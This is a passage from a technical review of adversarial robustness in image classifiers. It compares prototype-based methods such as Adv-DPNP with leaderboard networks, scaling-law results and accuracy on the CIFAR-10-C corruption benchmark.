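The first row is the fairest comparison with prototypes because its network is small. Its model scores 4.6 points higher in clean accuracy and 6.9 points higher in robust accuracy than the best variant of Robust Alignment, which uses the same type of network without generated images. The training settings also differ, but each gap is at least about twice the largest CIFAR-10 difference between rows in the table of small networks.

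In the first three rows, the network grows while the data stay the same. Robust accuracy rises by 7.6 points and clean accuracy by 1.4, so a larger network mainly adds robustness. Between the third and fifth rows, the network type stays the same, but the training images are better and half as many. Both accuracies rise by about 4.5 points, though some of this improvement may come from other changes in training.

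On CIFAR-100, the improvement was even greater. The best earlier network that used no outside photographs was a WideResNet-70-16 trained with a million generated images, which had 63.56% clean and 34.64% robust accuracy. Wang, Pang and colleagues reached 75.22% and 42.67% with the same type of network and 50 million generated images. Better data raised clean accuracy by nearly 12 points, compared with about two for Adv-DPNP.

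The best clean accuracy in the table, 93.68%, is still below that of the best classifiers without adversarial training, which are close to 100% on CIFAR-10. It is only about one percentage point below the 94.78% that RobustBench lists for a WideResNet-28-10 with standard training, but that network is much smaller and was trained without generated images.

Diffusion models may also help shape the latent space. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) reports that aligning a classifier's features with those of a diffusion model during training consistently improved adversarial training, beyond what generated images alone achieve. The diffusion model's features are only partly robust. The method resembles the guidance methods described earlier, but uses a generator instead of a clean classifier.

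### How accuracy grows with data and compute

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, measured these effects systematically. They trained eight WideResNets with 6 to 316 million weights on 5 to 100 million generated images. The images came from seven generators of different quality. They then fitted a formula for the loss of a network with $N$ weights trained on $D$ images,

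$$L(N, D) = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E.$$

The first term shrinks as the network grows, and the second shrinks as the number of images grows. The last term, $E$, is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large network and unlimited images. $B$ and $E$ depend on image quality. In one fit, $E$ was 0.56 for images from a good generator and 0.48 for hypothetical images that matched the real ones perfectly.

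The formula shows how to divide a fixed amount of computation. With good images, the best network size grows roughly as the 0.48th power of the computation and the best number of images as the 0.52nd power. Someone with a hundred times the computation should therefore make the network about nine times larger and train it on about eleven times as many images. With poor images, more of the computation should go into a larger network.

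Bartoldson and colleagues tested the advice by training new networks. The WideResNet-82-8 in the table has 79 million weights, and they trained it with as much computation as the earlier record network, a WideResNet-70-16 with 267 million. The smaller network's robust accuracy was 0.9 points higher. Another network, trained entirely on generated images, reached 93.27% clean and 71.7% robust accuracy, although the image generators were trained on CIFAR-10 photographs.

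Training their most robust network took more than $10^{21}$ arithmetic operations. By a rough estimate, that is thousands of times as many as training a ResNet-18 for 110 passes over the data. Prototypes require little computation by comparison, so even a small gain could be useful where computation is limited.

The fitted formula predicts that robust accuracy would level off near 90% even with unlimited computation and perfectly realistic images. Getting close to that would take about $10^{30}$ operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the AI chips available in 2024. The largest training run used about a billionth of that computation, so both estimates are extrapolated far beyond the data. They also depend on using the same kind of network and training method, so a more efficient method would change them.

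### Perturbed images that no longer fit their labels

Bartoldson and colleagues then asked whether the predicted ceiling comes from the networks or from the test. AutoAttack had fooled their best network on 2,629 of the 10,000 test images. Three members of the research team and GPT-4 tried to classify the attacked versions of those images. Assuming people would classify the other 7,371 images correctly, the three team members' average accuracy on the whole attacked test set would be 90.46%, close to the predicted ceiling.

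An attacked image counted as valid if at least two of the four people labelled it correctly, or if one did so with high confidence. The other 727 images were invalid. In about 280 of these (39%), the network and most of the people chose the same wrong class. Most of the rest showed no clear object. Without the invalid images, the network's robust accuracy would be 79.49% instead of 73.71%.

This qualifies two arguments from the discussion of causes. Raghunathan and colleagues assumed that people classify perturbed images as accurately as clean ones, which isn't true of these images. Zhang and colleagues gave an example in which a perturbation changes the correct class. It may apply to about 3% of the CIFAR-10 test set, at least when the attacker targets a very robust network, although it seemed irrelevant to photographs.

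In preliminary experiments, attacks during training also produced invalid images, which no longer matched their labels. Training on these wrong labels could lower clean accuracy, as Balaji and colleagues had suggested with the example of a bird altered to resemble a deer. Neither prototypes nor additional photographs would correct the labels.

The study is small, and its three participants were all members of the research team. CIFAR images are also hard to recognise even before an attack, and the two 90% figures could be close by coincidence. Still, the study suggests that the room for improvement on this test is smaller than the gap between 74% and 100%.

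### Prototypes on the leaderboard

RobustBench ranks networks by the lowest robust accuracy measured with any accepted attack, whether AutoAttack or one written for a particular network. The project's description, reproduced in Ecosyste.ms' *robustbench*, requires that a defence generally have non-zero gradients, make no random choices, and run no optimisation loop while classifying. In April 2026, the newest entries dated from 2024, so the list is a poor guide to later methods, including Adv-DPNP.

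Judging by their titles and notes, none of the leading RobustBench entries for CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100 uses class prototypes. The most similar method is hypersphere embedding, which ranks 62nd on CIFAR-10. An early version of the site, *A standardized benchmark for adversarial robustness*, ranked it 14th in November 2020. The table compares it with two other networks of the same design, all three trained without extra data.

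| WideResNet-34-20, CIFAR-10 | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Hypersphere embedding (2020) | 85.14% | 53.74% |
| *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (2020) | 85.34% | 53.42% |
| *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* (2021) | 86.43% | 54.39% |

The first two differ by 0.3 points or less on each measure. The third, which came from a study of ordinary training settings such as the learning rate, is better on both. This again suggests that careful tuning can matter as much as the arrangement of the latent space.

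The most striking gains in clean accuracy come from combining an accurate network with a robust one. On the RobustBench list for CIFAR-100, the mixture MixedNUTS has 83.08% clean and 41.80% robust accuracy. Its clean accuracy is 7.9 points higher than that of the network of Wang, Pang and colleagues, and its robust accuracy is 0.9 points lower. Another mixture has higher clean accuracy (85.21%) but lower robust accuracy (38.72%). Both mixtures need a second large network, and RobustBench lists both as using outside data.

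Prototypes could still help networks that already have plenty of data. The main evidence so far is for hybrid prototypes, which *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (Wang, 2026) added to several leading networks. In the strongest network from Bartoldson and colleagues, they raised measured robust accuracy but lowered clean accuracy.

A result on the leaderboard shows that gains of this kind can disappear under a different attack. Adding a module called MeanSparse to the same network raised its accuracy under AutoAttack from 73.71% to 75.28%. An attack that replaced the module with a smooth approximation when computing gradients then lowered the figure to 73.10%, below the original network's accuracy.

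## Accuracy under common corruptions

Common corruptions, such as fog, camera shake and heavy compression, degrade images without an attacker. Adv-DPNP, which combines class prototypes with adversarial training, classified 76.73% of corrupted CIFAR-10 images correctly, compared with 76.16% for ordinary adversarial training. Its lead was larger on clean images. Training with a much smaller perturbation budget, or on images altered in many different ways, raised accuracy on corrupted images far more than Adv-DPNP did.

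### How CIFAR-10-C and ImageNet-C work

Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, built ImageNet-C by applying 15 types of damage to the ImageNet validation images:

- *Noise:* Gaussian noise, shot noise and impulse noise
- *Blur:* defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom
- *Weather:* snow, frost, fog and changes in brightness
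- *Digital:* changes in contrast, elastic stretching, pixelation and JPEG compression

Each type has five severities, so every photograph appears in 75 damaged versions. CIFAR-10-C is built the same way from CIFAR-10. Hendrycks and Dietterich added four more types (speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter and saturation) so that researchers could tune their methods without using the main 15. They discourage training on any of the test corruptions, because the benchmark is meant to measure how well a network performs on corruptions it wasn't trained on.

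With $K$ corruption types, and with $A_{k,s}$ for the accuracy on type $k$ at severity $s$, the usual summary is the plain average

$$\bar{A} = \frac{1}{5K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{s=1}^{5} A_{k,s}.$$

Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2021), in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Common Corruptions*, tested a small ResNet with standard training. Its clean accuracy was 95.1%. On CIFAR-10-C, its accuracy averaged 74.6%, ranging from 87.6% at the mildest severity to 57.9% at the highest.

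### Why resistance to attacks need not help against fog

Corruption accuracy is an average over types of corruption that don't depend on the network, whereas robust accuracy depends on the worst permitted perturbation, and neither determines the other. For example, halving the contrast of an image whose pixel values average 120 changes a pixel value of 200 to 160. This change of 40 levels is five times the usual limit of 8 on adversarial perturbations, and adversarial training doesn't directly control what the network does that far from the original image.

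A network can handle randomly corrupted images well and still fail under adversarial attack. *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?* (2019) cites proofs of this. Hendrycks and Dietterich found a practical example in adversarial logit pairing, a defence that other researchers had already broken. On sequences of slightly altered images, a network trained with this defence changed its prediction between neighbouring images about 41% less often than one trained without it.

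Some robustness carries over to common corruptions, however. Kireev and colleagues found that adversarial training with a tiny budget improved accuracy on corruptions that change the image about ten times as much as the budget allows. Experiments are therefore needed to determine how much carries over, and to which corruptions.

### Adv-DPNP on corrupted images

Zarei Sabzevar and colleagues tested their adversarially trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10-C without further training. They averaged the results over all 19 corruption types, including the four intended for tuning.

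| Method | Clean accuracy | Accuracy on CIFAR-10-C | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adv-DPNP | 84.63% | 76.73% | 7.90 |
| Adversarial training | 83.78% | 76.16% | 7.62 |
| TRADES | 81.38% | 73.84% | 7.54 |
| Hypersphere embedding | 80.28% | 73.20% | 7.08 |
| MART | 79.60% | 69.04% | 10.56 |

Adv-DPNP was the most accurate of the five methods at every severity. But its lead over adversarial training shrank from 0.85 points on clean images to 0.57 points on corrupted ones, so it lost more accuracy to corruption than adversarial training did. The prototypes therefore gave no apparent protection against corruptions beyond what came with higher clean accuracy.

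All the networks except MART lost between seven and eight points, so they rank in the same order on corrupted images as on clean ones. Hendrycks and Dietterich saw a similar pattern on ImageNet-C, where newer network designs did better mostly because they were more accurate on clean images.

The lead of 0.57 points could also be partly chance. When Kireev and colleagues trained one of their methods three times, its accuracy on CIFAR-10-C had a standard deviation of 0.2 points. With that much variation, two equally good methods would occasionally differ by 0.57 points or more.

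In an independent test, hypersphere embedding, a related method, was three points less accurate than ordinary adversarial training on corrupted images. It was also 3.5 points less accurate on clean images, so the weakness isn't specific to corruptions. The corruption accuracy reported for Adv-DPNP comes from its own designers.

### Standard training, smaller budgets and varied images

The comparison by Zarei Sabzevar and colleagues includes no network with standard training, so it doesn't show whether any of these methods helps against corruptions. The best available substitute is Kireev and colleagues' PreActResNet-18, which has nearly the same design. Its average accuracy of 74.6% is about two points below Adv-DPNP's.

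However, the two averages cover different corruptions, because Kireev and colleagues used only the main 15 types. The four extra types can be easier. One of their adversarially trained networks had 82.7% accuracy on the main 15 and 86.6% on the other four, which would give about 83.5% over all 19. The training settings also differ. With the usual budget of 8/255, their adversarially trained network reached only 73.8%, slightly less than with standard training. It is therefore uncertain whether Adv-DPNP beats standard training on corrupted images. Testing a ResNet-18 with standard training on the same 19 types would settle the question.

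A much smaller perturbation budget worked better. The next table gives results for the same PreActResNet-18, averaged over the 15 main corruption types. AugMix trains on mixtures of altered copies of each image, with a consistency term that encourages similar outputs for different copies. RLAT is a form of adversarial training that perturbs both the pixels and the features in several of the network's layers.

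| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy on CIFAR-10-C |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 95.1% | 74.6% |
| Adversarial, budget 1/255 | 93.3% | 82.7% |
| RLAT | 93.1% | 84.1% |
| AugMix | 95.0% | 86.6% |
| AugMix with consistency term | 95.0% | 88.6% |
| AugMix with consistency term and RLAT | 94.8% | 89.6% |

Adversarial training at 1/255 lowered clean accuracy by less than two points and raised accuracy on corrupted images by eight. Kireev and colleagues attribute the different result at 8/255 to the loss of clean accuracy, which also lowers accuracy on corrupted images. AugMix raised accuracy on corrupted images by 12 to 14 points and lost almost no clean accuracy. The half-point difference between Adv-DPNP and ordinary adversarial training is small compared with these gains.

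None of these alternatives replaces training at the usual budget for defending against attacks. Kireev and colleagues note that robustness to attacks doesn't extend far beyond the training budget, so a network trained at 1/255 would probably do poorly against attacks at 8/255.

The benefit also shrank on larger photographs. On 100 ImageNet classes, accuracy on corrupted images was 47.5% with standard training, 47.7% with adversarial training at the best budget, and 59.3% with AugMix and its consistency term.

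### Which corruptions improve and which worsen

An average can hide large losses on particular corruptions. *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues, 2019) compared a WideResNet-28-10 trained normally with one trained adversarially on 15 corruption types, with speckle noise and Gaussian blur replacing the usual Gaussian noise and frost.

| Images | Standard | Adversarial | Change in points |
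|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 96.26% | 87.25% | −9.01 |
| Glass blur | 56.77% | 80.17% | +23.40 |
| Shot noise | 67.73% | 82.75% | +15.02 |
| Pixelation | 73.17% | 85.31% | +12.14 |
| Contrast | 82.25% | 77.00% | −5.25 |
| Brightness | 94.93% | 87.05% | −7.88 |
| Fog | 89.97% | 72.63% | −17.34 |
| Average of all 15 | 77.28% | 80.95% | +3.67 |

Adversarial training raised accuracy on eight of the 15 types and lowered it on seven. Whether this counts as an improvement depends on the measure. Hendrycks and Dietterich proposed the mean corruption error (mCE), which divides the error on each type by that of a baseline network before averaging:

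$$\text{mCE} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{\sum_s E_{k,s}(f)}{\sum_s E_{k,s}(f_0)}.$$

Here $E_{k,s}$ is the error rate and $f_0$ is the baseline. With the standard network as the baseline, the adversarially trained one has an mCE of 108%, worse than the baseline's 100%, even though its average accuracy is higher. The error rose from 10.0% to 27.4% on fog, a ratio of 2.7, and fell from 43.2% to 19.8% on glass blur, a ratio of 0.46. The change on glass blur is larger in percentage points, but in the mCE it offsets only about a third of the increase on fog.

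### Coarse and fine patterns in an image

Yin and colleagues explain these differences by spatial frequency. Any image is a sum of wave patterns. Low frequencies are gradual changes across the picture, such as a bright sky above a dark field, and high frequencies are fine detail such as edges and texture. Noise adds a lot of high-frequency detail, and blur removes it. Fog and reduced contrast mainly alter the low frequencies.

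To test the explanation, the researchers added one wave pattern at a time to 1,000 test images, each with the same overall size, and measured the errors. The standard network made many mistakes at all but the lowest frequencies. Adversarial training made the network much more resistant to the higher frequencies but somewhat less resistant to the lowest. When the added noise contained only the lowest frequencies, the standard network made less than half as many errors as the adversarially trained one. *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models* (2023) credits Tsuzuku and Sato with similar findings from the same year as this experiment.

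Adversarial training thus seems to make a network rely less on fine detail and more on coarse patterns. *Improving robustness against common corruptions with frequency biased models* (2021) also attributes the gains on noise and blur to this shift, since these corruptions mostly damage fine detail.

Some of the adversarially trained network's lower scores in the table, though, are simply due to its lower clean accuracy. Under brightness changes, for example, it scored only 0.2 points below its clean accuracy. Even on contrast it lost less than the standard network, 10 points against 14. Fog is the only one of the 15 corruption types on which it lost more, 15 points against 6.

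Kireev and colleagues' experiments separate the two causes better, because small perturbation budgets hardly change clean accuracy. In the next table, the budget limits the overall length of the perturbation rather than the change to each pixel value. A length of 0.1 corresponds to changing every value in a CIFAR image by about 0.5 on the 0–255 scale, and a length of 1 to changing it by about 4.6.

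| Corruption | Standard | Budget 0.1 | Budget 0.5 | Budget 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 47.1% | 83.4% | 83.8% | 78.4% |
| JPEG compression | 79.3% | 90.2% | 86.7% | 81.5% |
| Contrast | 76.4% | 63.5% | 50.5% | 44.0% |
| Fog | 88.5% | 77.5% | 61.5% | 54.1% |
| Average of all 15 | 74.6% | 83.4% | 79.4% | 73.7% |

Adversarial training with a perturbation budget of 0.1 lowered clean accuracy by only 1.5 points compared with standard training, but it lowered accuracy by 11 points on fog and 13 on contrast. The small loss in clean accuracy can't explain such large drops, so adversarial training seems to make networks more sensitive to these two corruptions. Adv-DPNP probably shares this weakness because it learns from the same kind of perturbed images. This is a guess, since the first version of its paper reports only averages over all 19 corruption types.

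Frequency doesn't fully explain accuracy under corruption. Yin and colleagues trained a network on random noise with the same mix of frequencies as fog. The network became more resistant to low-frequency patterns, yet its accuracy in the densest fog fell from 74.3% to 46.3%. They suggest that a network can learn to ignore fine detail but not coarse patterns, because coarse patterns carry most of the information in natural images.

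The weakness to fog is avoidable too. Yin and colleagues also trained a network with AutoAugment, which applies a learned mixture of image alterations, but left out the brightness and contrast changes. The network's accuracy was 94.6% on fog, 95.3% on contrast and 86.1% on average. Its clean accuracy was 96.9%, slightly higher than with standard training.

### Attacks on images unlike the training images

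Corruption tests don't include adversarial attacks, and the usual attack tests start from clean images. *OODRobustBench* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2024) instead attacks images that differ from the training data. It covers 706 robust networks and 23 such shifts, and also tests six kinds of attack not used in training. For CIFAR-10 networks trained against attacks that limit the change to each pixel value, it reports that robustness fell by an average of 18% on shifted images, compared with 24% for ImageNet networks.

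Across the 706 networks, robustness on shifted images had an almost perfectly linear relationship with robustness on ordinary test images. Li and colleagues predicted from this that existing training methods are unlikely to achieve high robustness under such shifts. If Adv-DPNP follows the same relationship, its gain of about one point under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 would bring a similarly small gain on shifted images.
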